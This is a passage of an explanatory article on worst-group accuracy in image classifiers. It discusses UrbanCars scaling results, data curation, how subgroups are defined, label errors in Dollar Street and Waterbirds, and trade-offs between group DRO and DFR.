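UrbanCars is like Waterbirds but with two misleading cues. Each image shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup truck. The background is urban or rural, and so is a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The eight combinations of car, background and object are the groups. The table shows rank correlations across the 194 models.

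| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but size predicted almost nothing about accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the second object matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models became better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the object.

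The study also compared models of different sizes that shared a design, training set and image format. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on the worst group of cars. The study describes this as scaling reducing worst-group accuracy, but a safer conclusion is that size does not reliably improve it. On the worst group, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Nine of the 26 comparisons involve one model family, SigLIP and its successor, and these account for the whole loss. In the other 17, the larger model gained about 1.5 points on the worst group on average.

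Sarridis and colleagues place more hope in training data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the difference to filtering alone, although the two averages cover different models. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated collection of similar size, averaged only 49.7%, so filtering does not always help, and its effect probably depends on what the filter keeps.

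The wording of the category names also had some influence. With a larger set of phrases, the correlation between model size and performance on the worst group of cars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still well below the ImageNet figure. The study covers only public models and artificially composed pictures of cars, and larger proprietary models may behave differently.

### Whether every subgroup has to pass

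A buyer might require a classifier to reach 95% accuracy in every subgroup. Somebody then has to list the subgroups, and any list can be made longer by adding attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 50,000 images has an average of about 49 images per combination. If every image is its own subgroup, a single error reduces worst-group accuracy to 0%.

Short lists have the opposite problem, because a listed subgroup can hide another one inside it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, rearranged CelebA so that the blond men wore no glasses in the training set and all wore glasses in the test set. Although the list of groups stayed the same, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average stayed at about 92%.

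In practice, researchers can choose the groups before testing, based on who will use the classifier and where an error would do most harm. Each group needs enough images, about 1,800 to measure an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point. If a search program or a user's complaint later points to another group, researchers can collect new images of it. Testing on the images that first suggested the problem would exaggerate it if the classifier did badly on them partly by chance.

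Some accuracy gaps between groups are poor evidence about the classifier because the labels are worse for one group. In Dollar Street, a photograph of a straw mat may have the label "bed" because somebody sleeps on it. *Culture Affordance Atlas* adds the object's usual name to such images. To score ImageNet classifiers on Dollar Street, Richards and colleagues also had to match its topics to ImageNet's categories, and they matched "salt" to "salt shaker", "light sources" to "table lamp" and "toys" to "toyshop". A classifier can therefore be marked wrong for correctly recognising a candle or a bag of salt. If such objects are more common in poorer homes, the measured gap is larger than the real one.

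The Waterbirds data set also had wrong labels, with three species of landbird labelled "waterbird". After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

In other cases, one group's images are harder to classify. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same object and recorded how each image differed. The gaps in accuracy between income groups and regions were most closely associated with unusual textures, partly hidden objects and dark photographs.

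A classifier can be more accurate for one group than another just because the groups have different mixes of cases. Suppose it is right about 95% of X-rays with one disease and 70% of those with another, for men and women alike. If the easier disease accounts for 80% of the men's X-rays and 40% of the women's, the classifier's overall accuracy is 90% for men and 80% for women. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

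*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a real case of this in classifiers for pneumothorax, which had performed differently for men and women for unknown reasons. A classifier gave pneumothorax a higher confidence score whenever an X-ray showed a chest drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. The researchers then compared performance on men and women in a test set where drains were equally common in both. They concluded that the original gap appeared to come from differences in how often men and women had drains.

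This kind of explanation helps in choosing a remedy, but it excuses the classifier's errors only if the labels are wrong. When a stove is hard to recognise because the kitchen is dark, the classifier still gives the person who lives there a wrong answer. If people also fail on the same images, a better camera may help more than a better classifier.

The remaining objection is that improving performance on the worst group can reduce it on the others. Jo and colleagues list these results for Waterbirds and CelebA, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training set.

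| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.6 points, while DFR helped the worst group nearly as much and lowered the average by only 0.3 points. On CelebA, however, DFR reduced the average more than group DRO did and helped the worst group less. The loss therefore depends on the method, the data and the images the classifier will be given. Liu and colleagues found that both methods raised the average on Waterbirds, probably because mismatched birds make up half of the test set.

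Where a trade-off remains, someone has to decide how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a new training method lowers accuracy by four points on the 9,800 common images in the opening example and raises it by 30 points on the 200 rare ones. It adds 392 errors and removes 60, so it is worth using only if an error on a rare image does at least about 6.5 times as much harm as one on a common image. That could be true if the rare images show untreated collapsed lungs, but is unlikely if they are holiday photographs. If the program can recognise the rare images, its designers may be able to keep the old method and send those 200 to a person.
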